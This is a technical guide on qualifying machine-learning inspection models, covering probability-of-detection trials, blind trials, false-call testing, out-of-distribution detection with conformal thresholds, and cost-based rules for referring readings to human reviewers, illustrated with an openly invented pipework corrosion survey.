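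Many analysts use a quicker calculation, the Wald interval, which assumes the estimates follow a normal distribution. Knott and Schubert Kabban (2022), in *Confidence Interval Comparisons For Probability of Detection On Hit/Miss Data*, warn that trials of US Air Force inspections are commonly too small for that assumption. Kompanets and colleagues cite a minimum of 60 samples for a probability-of-detection curve. Xia and colleagues accept the Wald interval at about 60 samples if no important part of the range of flaw sizes has too few of them.

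The sizes of the defects in the test sample matter as much as their number. If the system finds every large defect and misses every small one, with no overlap, maximum likelihood can't produce an estimate of the POD curve, because a steeper curve always fits better. In a companion paper, Knott and Schubert Kabban (2022) list too little overlap among the reasons why a POD estimate may not exist or may be badly biased. The early pulsed eddy current trial that Burch reports found every patch with more than 50% wall loss and missed every patch with less, so its data can't be used to estimate how sharply POD falls near 50%. Xia and colleagues therefore centred their sample on the limit of detection and added a few flaws that are easy to see and a few that are impossible to see.

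A POD curve can also include a second condition. Kompanets and colleagues added a term for image resolution, in pixels per millimetre, with a third coefficient that describes how POD changes with resolution across all crack lengths. Resolution depends on the camera and its distance from the steel, and from the fitted results they conclude that one class of drone camera, working from up to 3 metres, has a higher POD than conventional visual inspection. That result could almost serve as a row in an operating envelope. To get enough photographs for a cruder check, they also shrank each of the 239 images by factors of two and four. The copies show how well the same cracks are detected at lower resolution, but they contain no new cracks.

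For the pipework, the engineer could add insulation thickness and the temperature difference in the same way. Each would add one coefficient instead of tripling the number of boxes. One coefficient is enough because the plain form of the curve assumes that 20 mm of extra insulation lowers the log-odds by the same amount on a hot pipe as on a cold one. If the engineer has reason to think otherwise, the curve needs another term, and the trial needs enough thickly insulated cold pipes to estimate it.

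### From 190,000 defects to a few hundred

An engineer can sometimes pool different test conditions that have the same physical effect on a measurement. In the pulsed eddy current formula, insulation thickness, temperature and patch size all affect the apparent wall loss, so an engineer could pool places with the same apparent loss and test them together. Xia and colleagues reduce the many variables that affect a radiograph to one, crack depth. They also cite a proposal by Koshti (2014) to merge crack geometry and X-ray set-up into a single flaw-size parameter. With a learned model, the engineer has to check that the pooling is fair. The formula uses only the time at which the decay curve bends, whereas the network receives the whole curve, and thick insulation changes more of the curve than the bend. If two places with the same apparent loss get very different scores, they shouldn't be pooled.

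Worst-case testing further reduces the number of defects needed. In the invented survey, the hardest places combine thick insulation with a cool pipe. If the engineer tests 46 defects in each of four groups (moderate or thick insulation, each with a matched or a cool pipe) and another 46 on large-diameter pipe that the training files barely cover, the total is 230.

Drawing 46 defects at random from the whole envelope would reduce testing further, but it measures only average performance, which can hide a corner where the model fails. If 5% of severe places lie in a corner where the model finds nothing, and it finds 97% of the rest, its overall POD is 92%. A 90/95 trial of the average would be correct to pass it, despite its failure in that corner.

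Simulation can supply defects that would be too expensive to make physically, and it records exactly where each one is. Xia and colleagues used a program called XRSIM to generate weld radiographs containing 105 cracks of random depth, width and position. They note that making more than 100 physical flaws at random locations in a weld would be enormously expensive. In *Machine Learning-Based Ultrasonic Weld Characterization*, Tempelman, Wachtor and Flynn (2025) trained a network on simulations of ultrasonic waves crossing a weld. Most came from a simplified two-dimensional model, and roughly 10% were full three-dimensional simulations, which take more computation. Including the two-dimensional examples improved results on three-dimensional simulations that the network had not seen.

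Developers can also augment real data, for instance by copying a flaw's recorded signal into scans of sound metal at different positions. ENIQ's machine learning guidance accepts both methods for expanding the training data if the technical justification describes them, and it allows physical reasoning and parametric studies as support.

Using such data for the final trial is riskier than using it for training. A hundred copies of one crack count as one crack in the 90/95 calculation. A trial on simulated defects measures how well the model performs on the simulator's output, which lacks whatever the simulator leaves out. Tempelman and colleagues found that real scans were noisier than their simulated ones, so they used a second learned system to turn a noisy scan into a clean one resembling the training data. This could help a great deal, but such a system might also remove a faint crack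 or add a false one, so a trial has to use raw scans and score the final answer. Their experimental check used one test weld with known defects, which is enough to show that the method can work but far too little for a POD. For the pipework, a sensible check would be to simulate each of the 40 or so real defects that the operator can get, and compare the model's score on each simulated defect with its score on the real one.

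The last option is to exclude some conditions from the envelope. Suppose a realistic specimen of insulated, corroded pipe costs £5,000, so the 29 specimens for thickly insulated cool pipes cost £145,000. If those pipes account for 3% of readings, excluding them adds about £15,000 a year in desk reviews. The trial would therefore take nearly ten years to pay for itself, not counting the cost of any insulation the operator opens because of those reviews.

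How much of this testing an operator must do depends on the component and the inspection. ENIQ's *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025) has the plant operator set a level, typically one of three, based on the component's safety significance and the inspection's role in keeping it sound. The qualification body then decides what evidence that level needs, considering how difficult or new the inspection is. A weld round a reactor pressure vessel would probably need replicas of the component with defects as realistic as possible. For less important work, flat plates with machined notches may be enough if the written argument links them to the real component, and a simple ferritic pipe weld can often qualify on the written argument alone. Using machine learning to interpret decay curves is new, so even a modest level needs more trials than usual. Machined notches are also doubtful substitutes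 for real corrosion here, because a network may treat a clean-edged slot and a ragged patch of corrosion quite differently.

### One blind trial for a frozen model

Traditional qualification uses open trials to validate the procedure and blind trials to confirm that the inspector can apply it. For a learned system, ENIQ recommends a single blind trial for both purposes, since the inspector's role has shrunk. The trial data must be new to the system, and no information about them can have influenced its development or the earlier justification.

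Test data can easily lose their independence from the training data by accident. The invented envelope requires three repeat curves at each place. If the developers split all the curves at random, two curves from a corroded patch may land in the training data and the third in the test data. The test then partly measures how well the model has memorized that patch. Splitting by place is better, and splitting by pipe is better still, because neighbouring patches often share a cause of corrosion, a jacket and a calibration point.

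ENIQ suggests that the qualification body include some defects below the target size, which the system is not required to find, to show how much margin it has. Suppose the target is 50% wall loss and two models each find all 46 defects of that size. At 40% loss, one finds 25 out of 30 and the other finds 5. Only the first has margin for a slightly worn probe or a pipe that is cooler than recorded. The misses at 40% also provide the overlap in size between found and missed defects needed to fit a curve.

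ENIQ also suggests treating flaw types that were under-represented in training as worst cases. An inspection physicist can't identify these from first principles, so the qualification body has to see an inventory of the training data before it designs the trial. If the inventory for the pipework listed 900 curves from 150 mm pipe and 12 from 500 mm pipe, the trial would need extra defects on the larger pipe.

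The blind trial is also the last check for overfitting. ENIQ describes the symptom as an indication that matters to a human inspector but that the model misses or misjudges. For example, a model that finds 99% of the defects in its training data but only 39 of 46 in the blind trial has probably learned particulars of its training files. Developers can check for overfitting earlier by training several models on different portions of the data and comparing them. If one model gives a defect a high score and another gives it a low score, there is too little training data to judge that defect reliably. ENIQ also wants evidence that performance improves as developers add labelled data, which helps to show whether the training set is large enough.

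ENIQ gives 100% detection of flaws at or above the target size as an example of a pass criterion, together with limits on sizing errors. How much a perfect score demonstrates depends on the number of flaws. Detecting ten out of ten demonstrates a POD of about 74% with 95% confidence, which falls short of 90/95, so the physical argument and earlier experiments have to supply the remaining evidence. Once the developers learn which defects the model missed, those defects can't be used in another blind trial, so a retrained version needs new ones. ENIQ allows qualification without a practical trial if a system has already worked in similar settings and the operator can show that the system's input data have not changed.

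### Testing on sound material

A model that calls everything a defect would score 100% in a trial made up entirely of defects, so measuring false calls requires a separate trial on sound places, with the model at the same threshold. The developers also freeze the threshold, because moving it changes both the detection rate and the false-call rate.

A single accuracy figure is not enough, because it can hide missed defects or false alarms. In the invented survey, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate, since 9,900 of the 10,000 places are sound. Kompanets and colleagues cite a case study on concrete bridges in which an algorithm was about 90% accurate but classified most surface irregularities as cracks.

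The gap arises in one of the UK projects that ONR discussed with industry. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station want a model to assess weld radiographs first and separate cleared films from films with defects. A second model would then classify the defects as actionable or acceptable, and a radiographer would check samples of the decisions. The target is the 90/95 requirement for actionable defects. According to ONR, the models are trained and tested on images of each defect type, with no normal images in either set. Such a test can measure detection and how well the second model grades defects, but not how often the first model would flag a clean weld. Most of the benefit of clearing films automatically depends on that rate. If the model can output only defect types, it will also assign one to every clean weld.

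To show with 95% confidence that the false call rate is below 5%, the model must inspect 59 sound places without a false call, since 0.95 to the power 59 is 0.048. Estimating the rate takes a larger sample. If the hypothetical model wrongly flags 20 of 400 sound places, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%, or about 300 to 750 false calls a year.

Few places are confirmed to be sound, because a place that nobody has opened may contain wall loss that earlier surveys missed. If the sound set includes such a place and the model flags it, the trial records a correct detection as a false call. Stripping 400 places at £1,000 each would cost £400,000, so the operator should take its sound examples from places where crews have already opened the insulation for other work. The set should also include harmless features that resemble damage, such as wet insulation, jacket seams and old repairs,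 in roughly the proportions found on the plant. In the bridge photographs, the most common false positive was a dark line.

### Published results

Few trials of machine-learning models for inspection report defect counts, detection rates, false calls and a comparison with people, all on the same material. *Learning defects from aircraft NDT data* (Prakash, Nieberl and colleagues, 2023) describes classifiers trained on 343 ultrasonic scans of Airbus A380 panels made of layered aluminium and glass fibre. Defects, mostly porosity, appeared in 99 of the scans, with up to 15 in a single scan. The best classifier applied a linear support vector machine, a simple dividing rule, to a description of the edges in each image. The paper uses a probability of detection (POD) function to argue that this classifier detects minor defects.

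Experts labelled the defects on the scans using the manufacturer's inspection reports. These are a reasonable source, but any defect the inspectors missed counts as sound material. Because their findings are taken as correct, the data can't show whether the classifier is better or worse than the inspectors.

Prakash and colleagues also summarise an internal study in which a support vector machine read scans of carbon-fibre parts and wrongly flagged 10% of sound examples. Its developers had only 37 annotated flaws among 222 training samples. On the pipework, that rate would mean 990 false calls a year, twice as many as the invented model makes. A separate study at the University of Augsburg used the same type of aircraft panel and excluded on average 97.36% of the component area from manual inspection. That is an impressive saving, but excluding an area is only a benefit if the area is sound.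 Prakash and colleagues report that the rate of true detections fell as training went on and that the network also flagged faults in sound regions. For welded stainless steel, they cite a neural network by Siljama and colleagues (2021) that reached an a₉₀/₉₅ of 2.1 mm. This is the most useful of the three results to an engineer because it gives a defect size with a stated confidence.

Human inspectors need the same scrutiny before they serve as a benchmark. Xia and colleagues had five people read the simulated radiographs twice, about a week apart, which gave 1,050 readings of the 105 cracks. Two of the five were inexperienced and did worse. In an early round, each person could adjust how the screen displayed the grey levels. They missed many more flaws this way, so the team locked the display settings and started again. Comparing a model with people using badly adjusted screens would have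 made the model look better than it should.

Flaws were the largest source of variation in that experiment. For a very tight crack, a few degrees of tilt relative to the X-ray beam can make an obvious mark disappear. This variation limits how much a frozen model's consistency can help. In the statistical model that Xia and colleagues use, the spread in the smallest detectable crack is the square root of the sum of the squared spreads from flaws, inspectors, flaw-inspector pairings, and repeat readings. If flaws contribute 8 units and the other three sources contribute 3 units each, the total is about 9.5, and a perfectly consistent reader that removed all three human terms would only reduce it to 8.

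The most direct comparison between a machine learning model and human inspectors uses photographs, not ultrasound or X-rays. Kompanets and colleagues compared their network's curve with two published curves for visual inspection of steel. One is a recommendation from DNV GL, a classification society, based on data and expert opinion. The other comes from trials by Campbell and colleagues in which inspectors typically worked at arm's length. The three formulas give these values.

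| Crack length | Network | Inspectors, Campbell and colleagues | Inspectors, DNV GL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mm | 74% | 52% | 45% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 300 mm | 95% | 99.5% | 88% |

The network does better than the inspectors on short cracks and falls between the two groups of inspectors on long ones. Kompanets and colleagues point out that Campbell's trials contained no cracks longer than about 137 mm, so the value of Campbell's curve at 300 mm is an extrapolation. At the threshold they chose, the network missed 10% of the cracks and produced false positives in 20% of the images.

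The comparison probably favours the network. Kompanets and colleagues selected the 239 photographs from routine inspections because inspectors' marks on the steel gave the crack's length, so a person had already found and photographed every crack in the test. Inspectors had also sometimes scraped the paint off at the crack tips, and the network may have learned to respond to scraped paint and marker pen. The training and test sets were split by photograph, so some bridges may appear in both. Since every test image contains a crack, the 20% figure covers only false marks in photographs that contain real cracks, and the rate could be very different for a drone photographing thousands of sound joints.

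## Detecting data from outside the approved conditions

A trial's results apply only to readings like those in the trial, so software has to check whether a reading from a new place falls within the operating envelope before anyone acts on the model's score. It can compare the recorded settings with the envelope table, then examine the signal's quality, then measure how much the signal differs from past ones. The table comes first because checking it takes almost no effort and gives a reason that a technician can act on, such as a galvanised jacket. The statistical detector comes last because it gives only a number, which is easier to interpret once the software has removed the bad recordings.

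### Settings and signal quality

In the invented survey, the data file for each place holds a value for every condition in the envelope table that the crew can check. The software rejects a reading if any value is missing or outside its approved range. Crews tend to leave blanks where a measurement is awkward, often at places with odd pipework. If a programmer fills the blanks with a typical value, such as 50 mm of insulation, the software treats an unknown condition as an approved one.

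The software should compare the tape measurement of the insulation with the plant records even when both are within the limit. If the records list 50 mm and the tape gives 89 mm, the technician may be at the wrong pipe, and the recorded wall thickness would then be wrong too. The software should refuse the reading until someone explains the difference.

Ryan and McDermid accept that simple sensor checks can show when physical equipment leaves its safe range. They also ask whether a system can tolerate a brief excursion. For a decay curve that lasts a fraction of a second, the relevant temperature is the one at that moment rather than the day's maximum, so the software needs time stamps on both the curve and the temperature reading.

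The signal checks should run on the instrument while the technician is still at the pipe, because a retake then takes a minute and a return visit may need scaffolding. The envelope already requires three repeat curves to agree within 5%. The instrument can also reject a curve that hits the top of its voltage range or fades into electrical noise before the bend appears. A recording set up for thin pipe may stop too early on thick pipe, because the time of the bend grows with the square of the wall thickness. The bend comes about seven times later for a 16 mm wall than for a 6 mm wall.

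The recorded settings are still useful in the statistical stage, because a weak signal that is normal through 90 mm of insulation is suspicious through 30 mm. *TARD* (2025), a method for detecting faults in industrial systems, separates control settings and environmental conditions from sensor measurements so that a change in operating conditions does not look like a fault. For the pipework, the engineer could compare each curve with past curves taken through similar insulation at similar temperatures, if there are enough of them.

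### Four ways to score an unusual signal

Researchers call the statistical stage out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The distribution is the population of readings that the training data came from, and a detector scores each new reading by how poorly it fits that population. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes detectors built into the model from detectors wrapped around it as separate software. A built-in detector is efficient, but its performance depends on the model, so developers have to set it up again if they retrain the network.

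Some detectors measure distance. A neural network turns the 200 voltages of a decay curve into a shorter list of internal numbers, called features, and calculates its final score from those. The Mahalanobis distance D of a reading from the average training reading is given by

D² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

where z is the reading's list of features, m is the average list over the training readings, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose there are only two features, the strength of the signal early and late in the decay, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and they have a correlation of 0.9. A reading that is 2 above average on both has D ≈ 2.1. One that is 2 above on the early feature and 2 below on the late one has D ≈ 8.9, although each of its values is unremarkable alone. The envelope table, which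 sets limits one row at a time, has no way to pick out that second reading.

The formula assumes that the readings form a single oval cloud. If half the training curves come from 150 mm pipe and half from 400 mm pipe, there may be two clouds, and a strange reading in the gap between them would be close to the overall average. Engineers can fit a separate average to each group and use the distance to the nearest one.

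The nearest-neighbour distance avoids that assumption. It is

d = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training reading. The choice of k has consequences. Suppose the training files contain 12 curves from 500 mm pipe, which form a group of their own. With k = 5, a new reading from a 500 mm pipe looks ordinary. With k = 50, its 50th neighbour has to be a curve from some other pipe, so the reading looks remote. The engineer is really deciding whether 12 examples count as coverage.

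Another approach uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Developers train it on normal signals, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error,

R = (1/200) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is a recorded voltage and x̂ᵢ the rebuilt one. "Normal" has to include corroded pipe. An autoencoder trained only on sound places would refuse most of the severe ones, and a person would have to read exactly the curves that the model was built to find. Averaging can also hide a local distortion. With voltages scaled to 1, an error of 10% in five of the 200 voltages gives the same R as an error of 1.6% in all of them. Hodge and colleagues note that reconstruction error is less accurate for data at the boundary of the distribution, and that adding a Mahalanobis distance, calculated on the compressed numbers, can improve it.

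A cheaper option is to use the model's own output. A classifier usually calculates a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. For raw scores a (severe) and b (sound), the probability of "sound" is

eᵇ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

and a low maximum probability marks a reading as doubtful. But the formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Raw scores of 0 and 4 give 98.2%, and so do −6 and −2, even if the network produces raw scores that low only for strange inputs. The energy score, −ln(eᵃ + eᵇ), keeps the overall level: it is about −4.0 for the first pair and +2.0 for the second, and higher values are more suspicious. Neither wins everywhere. In a comparison that Hodge and colleagues cite, no output-based score was best across all datasets and models, though the plain maximum probability did best overall. *Out of Distribution Detection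 for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which is about arc welding, warns that detectors added to a finished model often struggle with changes over time in manufacturing data.

The last approach trains several networks, for instance five that start from different random values, and measures how much they disagree:

V = (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

where M is the number of networks, pₘ is the score from network m and p̄ is their average. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 average 0.5, and so do five scores of 0.5. Agreement on 0.5 suggests a signal that is ambiguous in itself, while disagreement suggests that the training data did not settle the question.

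Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, list five sources of such uncertainty: noisy data, gaps in the data, extrapolation beyond the data, an unsuitable model and randomness in training. They say these can usually be quantified only together, so a large V does not prove that a reading is out-of-envelope. A small V is even weaker evidence that a reading is inside the envelope, because five networks trained without any galvanised jackets may all agree on a wrong score for one. Hodge and colleagues conclude that ensembles and similar approximations are not sufficient for most safety-critical use during operation, though they can help in verification and in systems with low safety requirements.

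### Setting the threshold

Each of these scores needs a threshold, and their raw values have no natural scale. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a way to set one that works with any score. The engineer holds back n normal readings, the calibration set, which played no part in training the model or the detector. For each new reading, the software calculates

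p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

and refuses the reading if p is 0.05 or less. With 999 calibration readings, 30 of which have scores at least as extreme as the new one, p is 31/1,000, or 0.031, so the software refuses it. The argument behind the formula is short. If the new reading comes from the same population as the other 999, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so it has a 5% chance of being among the 50 most extreme. With fewer than 19 calibration readings, p can never be as low as 0.05.

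The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The true rate varies from set to set, and Bates and colleagues give its distribution as Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is 0.05 × (n + 1) rounded down. With 999 readings, the rate will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. With 99 readings, it could be anywhere from 1.7% to 10%. They also provide an adjustment that makes the limit hold for the operator's own set with a chosen confidence. With 1,000 calibration readings and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The calibration readings must be independent, so three repeat curves from one place count as one reading.

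This explains most of the 8% in the invented example. Of the 10,000 readings, 300 lie outside the envelope. The threshold passes 95% of the other 9,700 and refuses about 485 that have nothing wrong with them. If the checks also catch all 300, the total is 785 refusals, or roughly 8%. A plant with no readings outside the envelope would still have about 500 refusals a year.

The 5% limit does not ensure that the detector finds strange readings. Software that assigned random scores would also refuse 5% of normal readings, but it would refuse only 5% of strange ones. A real detector finds more strange readings when their scores lie further from normal ones. Suppose the settings and quality checks catch 200 of the 300 outside readings, leaving 100 for the detector. Suppose also that normal scores follow a bell curve, and that scores for outside readings follow the same curve shifted up by two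 standard deviations.

| Share of normal readings passed | Normal readings refused | Outside readings caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 970 | 76 |
| 95% | 485 | 64 |
| 99% | 97 | 37 |

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen outside reading gets a more extreme score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%. Even with an AUROC of 92%, this invented detector lets 36 of the 100 outside readings through to the model at the 95% setting. Total refusals then fall from 785 to about 750, so a manager who judged the checks by the workload they create would think the weaker detector was an improvement.

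At that setting the detector refuses 549 readings, of which 485, or 88%, are normal. Bates and colleagues show how to control the share of refusals that are normal with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values of a whole batch and refuses only readings with strong enough evidence. The procedure suits a fraud team with limited time but not this survey, because outside readings are rare here. Limiting normal readings to a fifth of refusals would mean catching only about five of the 100 outside ones.

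Two mistakes can undo the calibration. One is to set several detectors to refuse 5% of normal readings each, then refuse any reading that at least one detector flags. Four independent detectors would then refuse about 18.5% of normal readings, or 1,800 a year. Setting each one at 1.25% keeps the total to 5% at most. The other mistake is to calibrate on readings that are not all normal. If 60 of the 1,000 calibration readings came from pipes with unrecorded wire netting, and those had the 60 highest scores, a 5% threshold would refuse only the top 50, and about one netted pipe in six would pass from then on.

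### Unusual, uncertain and wrong

Detectors measure how unusual the data looks, but the operator wants to know whether the model's answer is wrong. The model may correctly read the curve from an unusual 18 mm wall and misread an ordinary-looking curve in which a pit has been averaged out. Hodge and colleagues criticise authors who treat "in-distribution" as meaning "safe", and note that a system can also work safely in unknown conditions.

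Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common detectors don't measure whether a reading is out-of-distribution. Some measure how uncertain the model is, and others measure how far a reading's features are from those of the training data. The model can be uncertain about a patch from the most familiar pipe on the site because its wall loss is close to the model's threshold, and it can be certain about a reading taken through an unfamiliar galvanised jacket. Feature distance can also fail, because training favours only the features that separate severe wall loss from sound pipe. A curve from a galvanised jacket may therefore end up with the same features as one from stainless steel, and no threshold on those features can then separate the two.

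Li and colleagues report that the problem persists despite bigger models, more data, combinations of features and outputs, better uncertainty estimates and training on example outliers. They also find that models trained to estimate how common an input is have fundamental limits of their own. Their argument is about recognising where data came from, so an operator can still use the model's uncertainty to decide which scores to trust. An ambiguous reading from a familiar pipe may deserve a second look as much as a strange one. But it would be a mistake to record a reading as inside the envelope because the model was confident.

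A photograph is mostly background, so a detector that scores the whole image may respond more to lighting and surface than to the part. It could reject a photograph over a harmless change of paint, yet pass one showing a small crack of a kind absent from the training data, because everything around the crack is normal. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Under black ceilings its uncertainty may rise, although the ceiling has no bearing on collisions. They call for detectors that respond to what matters for the task, and describe the gap between performance on cases far from the training data and on cases close to it as an open problem.

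Concentrating on the part that the model uses creates a different weakness. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested detectors on images containing foreign marks, some of which resembled the region the model relies on. The figures below are AUROC percentages. Local outlier factor, in the last row, compares the density of readings around a given reading with the density around its neighbours.

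| Detector | Ink marks, similar | Ink marks, dissimilar | Colour charts, similar | Colour charts, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.0 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 74.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.7 | 62.1 | 81.3 | 74.2 |
| Local outlier factor | 85.3 | 64.3 | 82.4 | 82.1 |

The Mahalanobis detector did barely better than guessing on dissimilar ink, although marks that look nothing like the object would seem easy to detect. With colour charts, the gap between similar and dissimilar marks was small or absent, so the effect depends on the kind of mark, and an engineer can't assume that a good result for one anomaly carries over to another. The same work also tested industrial photographs of pills and metal nuts, again with marks that did or did not match the part's colour.

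For the pipework, there is reason to run one detector on the raw curve as well as one on the network's features. If the network relies mainly on the late part of the decay, a distortion in the early part may hardly affect the features, but an autoencoder trained on whole curves could still detect it. Neither detector can detect a crack in the steel that leaves the curve unchanged.

Mistakes in the training labels also make out-of-distribution data harder to detect. Hodge and colleagues describe a study that tested 20 detection algorithms with unreliable labels. Detection got clearly worse, in ways that were hard to predict, and many of the algorithms could not separate out-of-distribution samples from normal ones that the model had misclassified. Labels taken from past inspection reports are prone to such mistakes.

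### Experiments on industrial data

The most detailed factory experiment comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering and the carmaker Audi. In *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection on Image Data in Manufacturing*, Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues (2023) used 6,131 photographs of pressed parts, 3,345 of normal parts and 2,786 of faulty ones, taken with three types of camera. They tried to detect "non-semantic" changes, in which the objects stay the same but the images differ, because plant experts had told them that hardware problems such as poor focus or lighting caused most wrong classifications.

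They first reduced each image, which contains more than three million numbers (1,024 by 1,024 pixels in three colours), to a shorter description. They tried four descriptions: features from an untrained network, 2,048 features from a network trained on the task, that network's output probabilities, and its final yes-or-no predictions. They then tested whether a batch of new images came from the same distribution as the training images, and raised an alarm if the p-value was below 0.05. One test, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the two sets using all the numbers together. The other, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares one number at a time, with a stricter threshold to allow for the many comparisons.

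When 80% of the images served as the reference and the other 20% were left unaltered, no combination raised a false alarm. The team then simulated six camera faults on that 20%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected all six with every description, but the other test missed overexposed images when it used the output probabilities (p = 0.40). Batch size made a large difference, as shown by these p-values for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on output probabilities, where only values below 0.05 raise an alarm.

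| Images in the batch | Motion blur | Underexposure | Overexposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 600 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Jin and colleagues recommend at least 600 images per check, and the experiment does not measure how often the method would catch a single bad photograph. A small fault that affects every reading is easier to detect in an average of many readings than in one. If a fault moves every score by a tenth of a standard deviation, a threshold set to reject 5% of normal readings would reject about 6%, a difference too small to notice. The average of 600 readings would move by about 2.4 times its standard error, and a test on that average would catch the fault nearly 80% of the time. Monitoring over time is therefore the better way to detect such faults.

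The method also raised the alarm when the batch contained only faulty parts, and when it contained only images from a camera type missing from the reference set. An alarm about faulty parts is useful to a press shop, but each of those photographs could have been familiar and correctly classified. The camera result is closer to an envelope check, though a version number in the file would show the same thing without statistics. The team simulated all six hardware faults, with advice from manufacturing experts. Jin and colleagues leave the question of which changes harm the model's predictions to later work.

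For machinery, Han and Li (2022), in *Out-of-distribution detection-assisted trustworthy machinery fault diagnosis approach with uncertainty-aware deep ensembles*, combined several deep networks and had the system issue a warning when their uncertainty about a sample exceeded a threshold. The typical case is a machine that develops a fault absent from the training data, which an ordinary classifier would assign to one of the known categories. Han and Li report significant advantages on such samples in two case studies. The benefit for a pipework model is less certain, because the jacket or the pipe is more often unfamiliar than the damage. Uncertainty estimates can also depend on the method used. Wu and colleagues compared ensembles with two other ways of estimating a network's uncertainty on nuclear data, and the resulting uncertainty bands did not match.

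*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is one of the larger test collections now appearing. It contains more than 3.1 million photographs of 444 classes of object, taken with a prototype industrial sorting machine, and reports baseline results for 22 detectors. Its tasks range from outliers that closely resemble the normal classes to ones that look quite different, which is a sensible design for any operator's own test. In the pipework, a galvanised jacket might be a remote case and 95 mm of insulation a close one, and a detector that passed only the test with remote cases would be of little use near the limits of the envelope. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) examines the gap between research datasets and factory inspection, with experiments on changed conditions, noisy training data and how to choose a detector's settings without fitting them to the test set. An engineer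 who tries 20 values of k and keeps the one that catches the most test anomalies has fitted k to the test set, and needs fresh anomalies to measure the detector fairly.

### What to demand of a detector

Hodge and colleagues want developers to set measurable requirements at the start, such as a stated detection rate at a stated false alarm rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. In safety-critical work, they consider missing few outliers more important than a high AUROC, but they warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it. The engineer in the invented survey might require that the checks refuse at most 5% of normal readings and at least 90% of readings from each of five conditions: wire netting, a galvanised jacket, a worn probe, a pipe 40 °C cooler than the calibration point, and insulation 20 mm over the limit.

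The York review also finds that researchers have done little to verify these detectors in safety-critical fields, and that standard test data exist for images but are lacking elsewhere. An operator with decay curves therefore has to run its own trial, with the threshold fixed beforehand. Under the 90/95 standard used for defects, the detector has to refuse 29 out of 29 netted pipes, and testing five conditions takes 145 readings. The engineer should count rejections by the settings and quality checks separately, because a reading that the magnet test has already rejected provides no evidence about the detector.

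The detector must also be running during the blind trial on defects. If it refuses 6 of 46 corroded places, only 40 remain to demonstrate the model's POD, and 40 hits out of 40 meet the 90/95 requirement only for places the detector lets through. The six refused places count as referrals, and whether the operator finds them depends on the desk reviewer's performance.

Out-of-envelope readings are easier to collect than readings of severe corrosion. A technician can wrap netting or a galvanised sheet round a pipe of known thickness in a few minutes. The crew should do this on 29 different pipes, spread over the diameters and insulation thicknesses in the envelope, because 29 repeats on one pipe would mostly test the detector on that pipe.

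## Choosing which results go to a person

Each place in the survey requires a decision about whether to open the insulation, and a desk review is worth paying for only if it might improve that decision. Reviewing a place that is almost certainly sound wastes £50, and reviewing one that is almost certainly severe can do harm because the reviewer might clear it.

### What each choice costs

Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, put a cost on each kind of error, on each correct reading and on each refusal to answer, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Researchers now call the refusal a reject option. The same reasoning gives a referral rule for the invented survey. If p is the probability that a place has severe wall loss, the expected costs in pounds are

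clear the place: 500,000p

open the insulation: 1,000

desk review: 50 + 1,000p

The last formula assumes a perfect reviewer, who sends every severe place to be opened and no sound ones. Review is cheaper than clearing when 50 + 1,000p is less than 500,000p, that is, when p is above 50/499,000, or about 0.0001. Review is cheaper than opening when p is below 0.95, so a place with p between those two values should go to the reviewer.

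*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the general rule that a system should refuse to answer when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the cost of refusing. The survey fits this form once £1,000p is subtracted from the expected cost of each option, because a severe place costs £1,000 to open whoever finds it. Clearing then costs £499,000p, opening costs £1,000(1 − p), and review costs £50. The more familiar textbook version gives both kinds of error a cost of 1 and refusal a cost of c, so the system refuses when p lies between c and 1 − c, or between 0.2 and 0.8 if c = 0.2. The survey's range is lopsided because a miss costs 499 times as much as an unnecessary opening.

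Unequal error costs also change which places should be reviewed first when reviewers are short of time. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) study systems with a lower and an upper threshold and a fixed review budget. They show that if all errors count equally, the budget should go to the cases with p closest to 0.5. In the survey, a perfect review saves £450 at p = 0.5, but £948 at p = 0.002, where clearing and opening have the same expected cost. An off-the-shelf "most uncertain first" rule would therefore send reviewers to places where they save less.

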